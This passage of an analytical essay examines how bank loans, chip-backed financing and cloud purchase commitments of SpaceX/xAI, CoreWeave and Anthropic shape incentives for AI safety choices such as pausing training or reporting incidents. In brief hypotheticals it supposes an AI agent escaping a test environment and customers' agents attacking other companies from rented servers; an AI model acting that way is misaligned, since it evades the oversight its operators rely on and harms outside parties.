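Another part of section 7.03 might restrict open releases of AI models, apparently by accident. SpaceX may not license technology to outsiders, even nonexclusively, if it relates to a business that brings in more than 10% of group revenue. If the AI business passed that mark, xAI would seem to break this promise by publishing a new model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model) under an open license. That could matter for safety, because outsiders can strip the safeguards from published weights and the developer can't recall them. But on such a literal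 reading SpaceX couldn't license ordinary software to its customers either, so a court would probably read the clause more narrowly. The banks wanted to keep valuable technology inside the group, so they would have no reason to object if xAI sold access to the same model from its own servers, even if it was dangerous.

The financial covenant could encourage or discourage caution. Holding back a finished model reduces income, which makes the debt limit harder to meet. Pausing training saves money at first but may reduce revenue later. The ratio of debt to earnings doesn't include the chance of an accident in either case. If xAI cut its safety team and nothing had gone wrong by the end of the quarter, the savings would make SpaceX look slightly more creditworthy.

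### What the banks could find out

SpaceX had to send the banks audited accounts within 120 days of the end of each year and unaudited ones within 60 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. It also had to tell them about any of a long list of problems with its pension plans, whether or not they threatened repayment, and to report promptly anything that could reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect. That last clause would not require SpaceX to report that one of xAI's agents had escaped from a test environment if the agent did little damage.

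Section 6.02 entitled each bank to further information it reasonably requested about the "business, financial, legal or corporate affairs" of SpaceX or a subsidiary. A bank could presumably have asked for xAI's safety test results or a list of recent incidents. If SpaceX still refused 30 days after a written warning, that would be an event of default. This may be the contract's most useful clause for safety, because it doesn't depend on a material adverse effect. But a bank that disliked the answers would gain no right to delay a release, and telling a bank about an incident would not by itself inform regulators, customers or the public.

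The inspection clause let bank representatives visit SpaceX's properties, copy its financial records and talk to senior managers. SpaceX had to pay for no more than two inspections a year unless it was in default. A visitor to a data center sees servers and cooling equipment, which reveal very little about how a model behaves. To learn that, the bank would need access to the model and people who know how to test it, and the clause doesn't mention either.

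Some lenders prefer not to receive private information about a borrower, because they also trade its securities and could get into legal trouble for doing so while holding that information. SpaceX's loan agreement let them choose to receive only material that SpaceX had marked as public. Goldman Sachs, which administered the loan for the group, had no duty to look for broken promises or to pass on what it learned about SpaceX through other work. Each bank agreed to rely on its own analysis.

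Lenders may not learn much about AI risk from public documents either. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine and plays down the danger. A bank analyst who read it closely could conclude that safety was an ordinary business risk.

### A narrower meaning of serious damage

The bridge loan's definition of "material adverse effect" narrowed after the day of closing. On that day, the phrase included serious damage to SpaceX's business, operations or financial condition. From then on, it covered only serious damage to the ability of SpaceX and its guarantors to meet their obligations under the loan, to the validity of the contract or to the lenders' rights under it.

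If an accident had driven away most of xAI's customers but Starlink still earned enough to repay the loan, the banks' options would have depended on the timing. They could have refused to lend before closing if the loss was serious for the group as a whole, but after closing the accident would probably not have counted as a material adverse effect under the contract.

The banks also gave up some protection for later draws. Each time borrowers draw more money, they normally have to repeat the statements they made at closing. In section 4.02, the banks excused SpaceX from repeating three of them: that nothing had had a material adverse effect since the last audited accounts, that it faced no serious litigation, and that it had no serious environmental problems. If victims of an accident had sued xAI in the spring, the lawsuit alone would not have let the banks withhold the second part of the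 loan. SpaceX needed that money to pay off xAI's notes, so it had good reason to want the payment to be certain. SpaceX still had to confirm that it was solvent, that it was not in default, and that it was obeying the law, except for violations too small to threaten repayment.

### From a safety law to a default

In section 6.07, SpaceX promised to comply with all laws that applied to it and its subsidiaries. The contract's very broad definition of laws includes agreements with government bodies. Breaking any of three AI safety laws could therefore lead to a default. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These laws relate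 to four of the five safety decisions, but none of them requires a developer to stop training more capable models as a general precaution.

If xAI lost control of a model, somebody was injured, and xAI did not report the incident to California within the 15 days that SB 53 normally allows, several more things would have to happen before the banks could demand repayment.

1. **The violation must threaten repayment.** SpaceX keeps its promise as long as its violations, taken together, could not reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of the loan.
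2. **SpaceX must not be contesting the law.** If it challenges the requirement in good faith, sets aside enough money and notifies the banks where necessary, it keeps its promise even while it doesn't comply.
3. **A lender must find out and send a written warning.** The banks might learn about the incident from the news, months after it happened.
4. **The violation must continue for another 30 days.** xAI could use that time to file the missing report.
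5. **The lenders must want to act.** Those holding more than half of the loan have to agree to demand repayment, and they might prefer a fee.

Almost every case fails at the first step. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, can easily pay a $1 million fine, and so can any other company able to borrow $20 billion. A bank that demanded repayment on this ground would also risk a court finding that the bank itself was in the wrong.

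Fines could also cause a default through the clause on unpaid judgments, but the threshold is high. The banks could act if courts ordered SpaceX or its subsidiaries to pay more than $500 million that insurance didn't cover, and the orders stood unpaid for 60 days without a stay or a bond. It would take more than 500 violations of SB 53, fined at $1 million each, to exceed that amount. New York's penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation, so 168 violations would be enough there.

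The EU's fines are much larger, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue above about $16.7 billion could therefore owe more than the $500 million threshold in SpaceX's loan for a single violation. Outlook Business reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion. But even a fine of that size would not cause a default under the judgments clause if the company paid it on time.

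The European Commission can order a developer to take a model off the market, which is more likely to matter. If a developer earned nearly all its income from one family of models, such an order might make it struggle to repay its loans, so a lender would have reason to ask about compliance in advance. The same order would be less of a threat to SpaceX's banks because SpaceX has other income.

In nearly all of these cases, the developer's incentive comes from the law rather than the loan agreement. A developer may test its models or report an incident because it fears a regulator, and the compliance clause adds a second penalty only when the regulator's penalty is already serious enough to endanger the loan. A small safety violation can be a warning of a much larger accident, but the bridge loan gives lenders no right to act on it.

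### Anthropic's bank credit line

Anthropic included a bank credit agreement among the 33 exhibits to its October 2026 stock market filing, Rijo reports. Bloomberg had reported that the company first wanted about $10 billion and later moved toward $15 billion, six times its 2025 credit line. Morgan Stanley led the talks, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*.

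Several banks interested in the larger credit line hoped for roles in the share offering, Outlook Business reported, as Bank of America did with OpenAI. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs both contributed to the 2025 line, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*, and both appear as underwriters on the prospectus cover. A bank that insisted on unusual safety terms might have risked its fees from the offering.

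Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the interests of people outside the company, but its loan agreements still bind it. If a covenant conflicted with the company's mission, the directors could ask the banks for a waiver or repay the loan from the company's ample cash.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could complicate a common clause that lets lenders demand repayment if control of the borrower changes hands. Lenders include this clause because they chose to lend to a company under its existing leaders. SpaceX's loan agreement makes a change of control an event of default and names Elon Musk, his family and entities they control as permitted holders. Some loan agreements also treat the replacement of most of the board as a change of control.

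Such wording would suit Anthropic badly, because trustees who used their power over the board to replace most of the directors and stop a dangerous release might put the company in default. The banks and the company could avoid this by agreeing on an exception for the trust. The exception would matter more than it does now if Anthropic were short of cash, because it would then have to take the threat of early repayment seriously. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, which may reassure a lender who worries that the trust will put safety ahead of revenue.

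### Fewer restrictions for stronger companies

Lenders often relax their terms as a borrower grows stronger. For example, once SpaceX completed a qualifying share offering, its loan's limit on some kinds of secured borrowing rose from $250 million to $1 billion. The general allowance for borrowing by subsidiaries changed from $1 billion to 7.5% of the group's assets.

Some credit agreements end certain guarantees and restrictions once two of the major rating agencies rate the borrower investment grade. If Anthropic had such a term, it would probably not benefit at first. Investment managers expect its debt to be rated BB, two steps below investment grade, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

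Letting restrictions lapse when a borrower reaches investment grade makes sense for lenders, because a stronger company is less likely to default. But the timing is bad for everyone else, because an AI developer would probably reach investment grade by selling more capable models to more customers, and an accident could then do more harm. The restrictions that lapse are mostly about debt and collateral, so losing them would not make any model more dangerous. However, a borrower might need a bank's permission to break a restriction, and the bank can ask for better safety in return, so it has fewer chances to ask when there are fewer restrictions.

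### Money from suppliers

Broadcom has agreed to accept $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, which have a narrower purpose than a bank credit line. Rijo explains that under the agreement, which took effect on March 31, 2026, the notes can only cover the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for its chips. Anthropic can't draw any of the money as cash.

Anthropic adds each quarter's interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so the interest itself accrues interest. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at the normal rate of 9%, or about $1.90 billion at the 13% rate for notes issued during a breach.

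These terms make it easy for Anthropic to keep renting chips, because it can add computing power without spending cash at the time. The higher rate gives Anthropic a reason to keep its promises to Broadcom, because each $1 billion of notes issued during a breach costs an extra $40 million in the first year, before compounding. But a chip supplier has little commercial reason to ask for promises about testing models, or to welcome a pause in training them.

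Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic funding that depends on milestones, and some of it is for buying shares. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity.

Revenue targets reward a developer for selling more and selling sooner. Suppose a supplier will provide $5 billion if annual revenue reaches $100 billion by a certain date, and the developer expects to reach $102 billion. Its staff ask for three more months to test a new model, a delay that would cut revenue by 3%. The developer would then miss the target by about $1 billion and lose the $5 billion of funding as well as the sales. If it expected revenue of $120 billion, the same delay would not affect the funding. A developer is therefore under the most pressure to skip tests when it expects to only just meet a target. The target also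 gives it some reason to be careful, because an accident could drive customers away and make it miss the target, but this reason is weaker because the accident may never happen, while a delay is certain to reduce sales.

Amazon's terms, by contrast, link money to computing capacity, which gives a developer a reason to take delivery of more chips. The developer could use them for safety tests or to serve customers with existing models, but the cost of leaving them idle would make a pause in training less attractive.

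Outsiders can't tell how strong these incentives are, because Anthropic blacked out the key numbers, including the revenue targets, the capacity units, the price of each group of chips and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. US securities rules allow a company to leave out such details if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not material to investors. Without the targets, outsiders can't work out whether three more months of testing would cost Anthropic nothing or several billion dollars. The missing conversion prices would show how much a supplier gains when Anthropic's shares rise, and so how far its interests differ from an ordinary lender's.

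## Loans secured on chips and data centers

SpaceX's bridge loan covered xAI, which trains models, but banks that lend against chips usually lend to a company that only owns the chips and rents them out. In May 2026 a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley and MUFG agreed to lend up to $3.1 billion to one such company, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V. DDTL stands for "delayed draw term loan", which a borrower takes in pieces as needed and repays by a fixed date.

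### A borrower that exists to own chips

DDTL V, one of CoreWeave's SPVs, buys servers containing AI chips, installs them at four data center sites and provides computing under two customer contracts. CoreWeave blacked out the customers' names, so outsiders can't tell from the agreement whether they are frontier AI developers.

The SPV can't sell computing outside the two contracts or enter a joint venture, and it can borrow only small amounts from other lenders. It must keep its money and accounts separate from CoreWeave's and have at least one independent manager whom the lenders approve. These rules help keep the chips and the customers' payments away from CoreWeave's other creditors if CoreWeave goes bankrupt.

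The lenders expect the customers' payments to repay the debt. Their collateral is all the shares in the SPV and nearly everything the SPV owns, including its rights under the customer contracts. CoreWeave also guarantees the debt.

### From the first draw to the last repayment

The SPV had until September 30, 2026 to draw the money. The lenders would advance at most 71.42% of the cost of the equipment, plus fees. A full draw, together with roughly $1.2 billion from CoreWeave, would therefore pay for about $4.3 billion of equipment.

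Before each draw, most of the new servers had to be at or near their data center. The halls that would house them needed a working power supply and contracts for enough power through the end of the customer's contract. For some draws, the customer also had to confirm that it had accepted the chips. With every request, the SPV had to calculate how much revenue the new servers would earn under the customer's contract, but it did not have to explain what the customer planned to do with them.

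The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, which adds about $140 million a year on a full $3.1 billion balance. The SPV repays some of the debt every month and must repay the rest by November 15, 2031.

If the SPV repaid these lenders in the first year, it would owe a fee roughly equal to the interest they would have earned over the rest of the loan. In the second year, the fee would be 2% of whatever it repaid early, or up to $62 million. These fees give the lenders leverage, which they could in principle use to make demands about safety.

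The agreement also controls what happens to the customers' money. Payments go into an account over which the lenders' agent can take control, and the SPV must use them in this order:

1. Running costs due within the next 60 days.
2. Fees and expenses of the banks that administer the loan.
3. Interest.
4. Repayment of the loan.
5. A reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's repayment.
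6. Other costs, including management fees to CoreWeave.
7. Dividends to CoreWeave, if the reserve is full, every payment is up to date and no default is pending.

If the SPV or a customer breaches a customer contract seriously enough to allow termination, the cash left after step 5 goes into a locked account. Because CoreWeave is paid last, it has good reason to keep the servers running and the customers satisfied, but nothing in the payment sequence gives it a reason to ask what the customers' models can do.

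### What the chips are worth and what the customer pays

Lenders whose loans are secured on property often watch two ratios. Loan-to-value is the debt divided by what the collateral would sell for. Debt service coverage is the cash a borrower has left after running costs, divided by the interest and repayments due over the same period.

CoreWeave's SPV must keep its coverage at 1.35 or more, measured each month over the previous three months. If coverage falls short, CoreWeave can add cash to make up the difference, but after an initial period it can do so in at most three of any four consecutive months. The loan's financial covenants set no limit on loan-to-value after the SPV has drawn the money, so chip prices could collapse without breaching those covenants as long as customers kept paying.

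Suppose a company buys chips for 100 with a loan of 70 and repays 14 at the end of each year. The table shows the loan-to-value ratio if the chips lose 30% of their remaining value every year, and if they lose 40%.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips losing 30% a year | Loan-to-value | Chips losing 40% a year | Loan-to-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 70% | 100 | 70% |
| 1 | 56 | 70 | 80% | 60 | 93% |
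| 2 | 42 | 49 | 86% | 36 | 117% |
| 3 | 28 | 34 | 82% | 22 | 130% |
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 58% | 13 | 108% |
| 5 | 0 | 17 | 0% | 8 | 0% |

If the chips lose 30% of their value a year and the borrower pays on time, the loan never exceeds their value at the end of a year. But the margin is thin enough that a rushed sale at the end of the second year, at 20% below the market price, would bring in about 39 when the lender is owed 42. If the chips lose 40% a year, the loan is larger than their value at the end of the second, third and fourth years. The loan exceeds the chips' value at the end of at least one year if they lose more than about 35% a year.

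Accounting values could hide the problem. CoreWeave's agreement depreciates chips evenly over six years, so after two years they would still be valued at 67 in this example. A lender that relied on that figure would believe it had a cushion of 25, but at the market price the cushion would be only 7. Hepp points out in Chicago Booth that faster chips displace existing ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth.

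The debt also grows larger than the collateral's value if the borrower stops paying. Suppose the customer leaves at the end of the first year and the borrower misses its next payments. At 8% interest, the debt grows from 56 to about 60 over the second year, while the value of the chips falls from 70 to 49.

So the customer's contract matters more to the lender than the chips do. In the first year the borrower owes 14 of principal and 5.6 of interest, and a coverage ratio of 1.35 requires the contract to bring in at least 1.35 times that, or 26.5, after running costs. Over five years the contract must bring in about 117, while the borrower owes the lender 87. The lender gets everything it is owed as long as the customer keeps paying, even if the chips become worthless. If the customer stops, the lender has to find a new one or sell the chips, possibly while other lenders are doing the same.

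This gives the lender some reason to care about an accident that could ruin its customer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an accident in the second year, and that it would halve the chips' resale value to 35. The lender would then lose 21 of the 56 it is owed, so the 1% risk amounts to an average loss of 0.21. An interest margin of 4.5 points would earn it about 2.5 over the same year. The margin has to cover other risks too, but a lender could easily accept this one without asking anyone to reduce it.

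### What the lenders check

CoreWeave's lenders set rules on many subjects. In the table, "after 30 days" means 30 days after the SPV learns of the problem or receives notice of it, whichever comes first.

| Subject (section) | What the SPV must do | When a breach becomes an event of default |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers (5.22) | Give the lenders the serial numbers of each rack of servers within 60 days of borrowing | After 30 days |
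| Warranties (5.22) | Have the sellers' warranties on the chips transferred to it, usually within 60 days | At once |
| Environmental law (5.09) | Obey it, and make reasonable efforts to see that others who occupy its properties do too | After 30 days, if the breach is serious enough |
| Data protection (5.17) | Obey the law and keep written policies | After 30 days, if the breach is serious enough |
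| Corruption, money laundering and sanctions (5.12) | Maintain and enforce policies against them | At once |
| Hedging (5.23) | Protect at least 95% of the expected debt against changes in interest rates | After 30 days |

CoreWeave redacted some passages, but the rest of the definitions, covenants and events of default contain nothing about how customers train, test or release models. A late warranty transfer can put the SPV in default at once, but a customer's decision to skip safety tests affects the loan only if it leads to a breach of the loan's terms.

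Under the environmental clause, the SPV has to try to stop any other company that occupies its property from polluting it. The lenders could have used similar wording for companies that run models on the SPV's servers, and the SPV could have passed the requirement on in its customer contracts.

The lenders receive a construction report every month and an operating report every quarter, and they must be told about physical damage or loss above $80 million. They can also ask for other information about the project. A similar right in SpaceX's case covered xAI's own affairs. CoreWeave's SPV may know how much power a customer's servers use, but it probably has no test results on the customer's models that it could give the lenders.

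Unpaid court judgments cause a default at $40 million here, compared with $500 million in SpaceX's loan. But only judgments against the SPV, its subsidiaries or its immediate owner count. Victims of an AI accident would more likely sue the developer, and a developer that lost such a case might still pay for its computing.

### Cutting off a dangerous customer

Suppose CoreWeave discovered that a customer's AI agents were using its servers to attack other companies. The quickest remedy would be to stop the service. But under section 6.10, the SPV needs the consent of lenders holding more than half of the loan to suspend or end a customer contract if doing so could reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect.

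In CoreWeave's agreement, a material adverse effect includes serious damage to the SPV's business or finances. The SPV has only two customer contracts, so losing one would probably cause such damage. Shutting down a few servers for an afternoon probably wouldn't. A lawyer could also argue that blocking dangerous activity doesn't suspend the contract, but an engineer facing an attack might not want to wait for that argument to be settled.

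A second clause applies no matter who stops the contract. If a court suspends it, the SPV has 90 days to sign a similar contract with a comparable customer, or the lenders can declare a default. The SPV doesn't get the 90 days if the customer contracts are canceled outright. Lenders therefore have a reason to worry about a government order that shuts down a customer's computing, but less reason to worry about one that only takes a model off the market, as long as the customer still pays for the servers.

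The loan terms restrict the SPV less when it does nothing. If a customer breaks an acceptable-use rule but keeps paying, the SPV can usually overlook the breach without the lenders' permission, unless doing so would cause a material adverse effect. It might need their permission to enforce the rule. In this way, a loan could make AI less safe, even though nobody wrote the clause with AI safety in mind.

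The lenders might well give permission, especially if the customer was committing crimes. They would have a stronger motive if the customer came under international sanctions, because they could then be breaking the law themselves. Section 6.11 forbids the SPV from using the loan in any way that would cause a lender to violate sanctions.

### The chips that Anthropic rents

The SPV that Apollo and Blackstone created in June 2026 depends on rent from Anthropic. Apollo's financing arm owns the SPV, and the SPV's $35 billion of debt stays off Anthropic's books, as Hepp explains in Chicago Booth. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover the shortfall if they sell for less than the outstanding debt.

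Broadcom's promise protects the senior lenders, who are repaid first. That protection let them charge an interest rate close to what Broadcom would pay. Hepp describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on chips.

In October, Bloomberg reported that the banks were arranging a larger deal, $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and other companies, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Under the proposal, Broadcom would support $42 billion of senior debt but not the other $18 billion, which was junior debt. Blackstone planned to provide $9 billion of the junior debt from its own funds and find other investors for the rest. The senior debt is separate from the $42 billion of notes that Anthropic can give Broadcom in place of rent.

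The table shows who would bear a loss if the whole $60 billion were for Anthropic's chips and Anthropic stopped paying before any of it had been repaid. It assumes that money from selling the chips goes to the senior lenders first.

| Chips sell for | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $42 billion | $8 billion | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $42 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |
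| $10 billion | $42 billion | Nothing | $32 billion |

The senior lenders recover their money in every row, provided that Broadcom can pay.

### Why a backstop changes what lenders study

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer stops paying, and that selling the chips would then leave the senior lenders 30% short. Without a backstop, they would lose an average of $1.26 billion on $42 billion of debt, which would give them a strong reason to examine the developer closely.

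Adding a guarantor that has a 1% chance of failing, independent of the developer's troubles, lowers the average loss to $12.6 million. Even if the lenders could make the developer perfectly safe, they would save only that amount, so they have little reason to spend much on studying the developer.

But the guarantor's failure may be linked to the developer's. If the guarantor had a 20% chance of failing whenever the developer did, the average loss would be $252 million. A senior lender would then most need to find out how the guarantor would cope with the developer's failure. Hepp argues that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom's own credit depends on making AI chips. If several large AI companies stopped paying at once, many used chips could reach the market together and push prices down. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before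 the 2008 financial crisis.

An accident that ruined only one developer would threaten the senior lenders less than a slump in the whole industry. If regulators forced Anthropic to withdraw its models while its rivals kept growing, those rivals might want the chips, and Broadcom could probably afford to cover any shortfall. The senior lenders would therefore be well protected against the kind of accident that better safety decisions at Anthropic might prevent. They would be more exposed to an accident so severe that governments restricted all frontier AI, but Anthropic could not prevent such an accident alone.

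Broadcom takes on the risk that the senior lenders shed, and it presumably knows more about AI than most banks. It could ask for safety conditions in return for its promise, but the promise also helps it sell chips, as do the notes it accepts from Anthropic.

The junior lenders have more reason to study Anthropic, but like OpenAI's banks, they could just charge more interest for the risk. One extra percentage point on Blackstone's $9 billion would bring in $90 million a year, enough to cover a 1% annual chance of losing the full $9 billion. Neither Chicago Booth nor EconoTimes mentions any financing condition on how Anthropic tests or releases its models.

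Chipmakers have backed other deals. In September 2025, Hepp notes, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy CoreWeave's unsold data center capacity through early 2032. If a CoreWeave customer got into trouble and left, Nvidia might end up paying for the unused capacity, so CoreWeave's lenders have less reason to find out whether a customer is reckless.

### Could lenders seize the chips to stop dangerous use?

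Dangerous use of the chips is not itself an event of default under CoreWeave's agreement, so the lenders would need another ground, such as a missed payment. Lenders holding more than half of the loan could then demand full repayment and have the collateral agent, the bank that holds the collateral for them, enforce their claims. Because the collateral includes the shares in the SPV, they could take over the whole SPV instead of selling its servers one by one.

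Lenders would usually want to keep the servers running. The agreement asks the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to seek "step-in" letters from the owners of data centers whose leases had not yet passed to it. Such letters typically let lenders keep the site by taking over the lease if the tenant defaults. After stepping in, the lenders would still depend on the customer's payments, which they would lose if they switched off its models to protect the public.

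Even lenders who were willing to lose the income would probably act too late. Many breaches become defaults only after 30 or 90 days, and the lenders then have to agree on what to do. An AI agent that has escaped its restrictions could do a lot of damage in an hour. CoreWeave's engineers, unlike its lenders, could respond within minutes.

Seizing chips also doesn't give a lender control of the model. A server holds a copy of the model's weights while the model runs, but the developer can keep other copies elsewhere and load them onto different chips. The lenders' collateral is what the SPV owns, which doesn't include a customer's weights. Before selling the servers, the lenders would have to make sure that nobody could recover a copy of the weights from them.

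A developer that lost the chips might still have to delay a training run or serve fewer users, and a small company with a single supplier might have to stop altogether. Anthropic has more alternatives. The June 2026 financing was meant to support more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic has arranged for several more gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027.

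Lenders that seize chips want the best price for them, and the highest bidder could be another AI developer that tests its models less carefully than the borrower did.

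## How fixed payments would affect a decision to pause

Although losing its chips may force a developer to stop training, having to keep paying for them may make it feel unable to stop, because the bills continue while its income falls. Anthropic could easily repay its banks, but it has also promised to spend about $900.9 billion, mostly on computing. That is 60 times the bank credit line it was finalizing in September 2026.

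Halting training would reduce income gradually, because existing models stay on sale and customers take time to move to rivals' newer ones.

### Why a promise to buy works like a debt

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion for cloud capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Like loan repayments, these payments don't shrink when revenue does, although Anthropic didn't borrow the money.

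Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 a year and spends 80 on computing. If it can cut its computing spending in proportion to revenue, a pause that halves revenue lowers its profit by 10, from 20 to 10. If the 80 is fixed, the same pause lowers its profit by 50, from 20 to a loss of 30.

A purchase commitment is harder on a pausing company than a loan in one way, because a borrower receives cash at the start and can save some of it for a bad year, while a buyer of computing receives only computing. It is easier in another way, because Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity. If a data center opens a year late, the payments for it are delayed too.

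Anthropic can get out of some of its commitments. Of the $895.4 billion it reported on November 2, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Its contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 lets either side leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But the reported total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

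### What Anthropic owes and what it holds

Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in a November 10 amendment to its stock market filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule used for the monthly averages below.

| Period | Commitments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
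| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $2.5 billion |

The final prospectus lists about the same total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026).

Against this, Anthropic held $112 billion of cash and equivalents and $19 billion of short-term investments on June 30 (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*). In November it received $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering. Anthropic announced that it also sold about $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares privately to seven technology companies. The buyers included Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, so part of Anthropic's cash reserves came from its suppliers.

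### A pause of six or twelve months

Anthropic's third-quarter results are a starting point for estimating what a pause would cost. The company had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its costs included $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for donations.

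Suppose that a pause began in October 2026, and that:

- Anthropic had $131 billion at the start, or $249 billion including both share sales.
- Revenue would otherwise have stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and the pause cut it in half at once.
- Anthropic paid its commitments on the reported schedule, spread evenly within each period.
- Everything else, such as salaries, cost $20 billion a year.

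The last figure is a guess. Third-quarter costs, excluding the donation charge and the short-notice computing, were about $10.5 billion, or $42 billion a year. That total still includes computing under long contracts, so other costs should be well below it.

On these assumptions, Anthropic would be short about $28 billion after six months and $57 billion after twelve.

| | Without the share sales | With the share sales |
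|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | $131 billion | $249 billion |
| Left after a six-month pause | $103 billion | $220 billion |
| Left after a twelve-month pause | $74 billion | $192 billion |
| How long the money lasts if revenue stays halved | About 21 months | About 34 months |

Anthropic could therefore have afforded a year's pause even before it sold the shares. If revenue fell to half its third-quarter level, it would still be $8.5 billion a quarter, well above the $4.7 billion Anthropic earned in the first quarter of 2026.

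Only about $34 billion of the $57 billion comes from the pause. If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would face the remaining $23 billion gap even without a pause. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Shortfall over a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | $57 billion |
| Revenue falls by a quarter instead of half | $40 billion |
| Revenue stops completely | $91 billion |
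| Other costs are $42 billion a year | $79 billion |
| Anthropic can also halve its computing payments | $21 billion |

If Anthropic could halve its computing payments, it would save about as much as it would lose in revenue from the pause. The easiest computing to drop is probably what it rents on contracts with short notice periods. Ending the SpaceX contract alone could save up to $11.25 billion over the year, after the notice period, if the $70.7 billion includes that contract.

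### Growth matters more than the pause

Over a longer period, the outcome depends mostly on whether revenue grows again after the pause. The commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. With $20 billion of other costs, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $137 billion to break even, roughly twice its third-quarter rate.

If Anthropic did not pause and its revenue never rose above the third-quarter rate, its $249 billion would last until about the end of 2030. If it paused for a year and revenue then returned to that rate, the money would run out about six months earlier, around the middle of 2030. The lack of growth would use up nearly all the money that the pause did not.

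Anthropic has been growing fast enough to avoid this. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, a pace that would double it within six months. But growth was down from 144% the quarter before, a slowdown Nolan (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

A pause could do lasting damage if customers left for good. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills are fixed. According to Kedrosky, about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. These customers could move much of their spending to a rival without breaking a contract.

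According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile, which is lower than in about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers possible. A company that can pay its bills in such a weak market can probably also afford a voluntary pause in a normal one. It might not be able to afford a pause during a slump, because the slump and the pause would draw on the same cash.

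### Companies with less room

OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show that it needed outside money even without a pause. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Revenue covered about 38% of costs, compared with 97% at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's revenue had been half as large and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been $27.5 billion instead of about $21 billion.

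The pause would have added less than a third to a loss that investors were already covering. But OpenAI would have had to ask them for more money just as it stopped improving its product, and they could have refused. Its finances have since changed, notably through the $122 billion share sale in March 2026, so these figures illustrate how a pause could affect a developer with large losses but can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI could pause today.

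A company with more debt could breach its loan terms while it still had plenty of cash. Suppose it owes $20 billion, earns $6 billion a year, and has accepted the same limit as SpaceX's bridge loan, which capped debt at 3.75 times earnings. Its debt is 3.3 times earnings. A pause that cut earnings by $1 billion would raise the ratio to 4.0 and breach the limit, even though the remaining $5 billion would cover a year's interest at 7% more than three times. Lenders could then ask the company to cut costs or start selling the model it was holding back.

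SpaceX could also pay for a pause at xAI by renting out its large data centers. Anthropic already pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in xAI's two Colossus clusters. If xAI stopped training and SpaceX rented the idle chips to a competitor, SpaceX would lose less money, but the competitor could train faster. If Anthropic canceled its contract during its own pause, SpaceX would lose up to $15 billion of income a year.

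A company that only owns chips can absorb much less lost income. In the earlier example of a loan of 70 secured on chips, the borrower takes in 26.5 after running costs in the first year and owes 19.6 in loan payments. If that income halved because a customer had paused, a reserve of the size CoreWeave's lenders require would last about five months.

### What developers have said about slowing down

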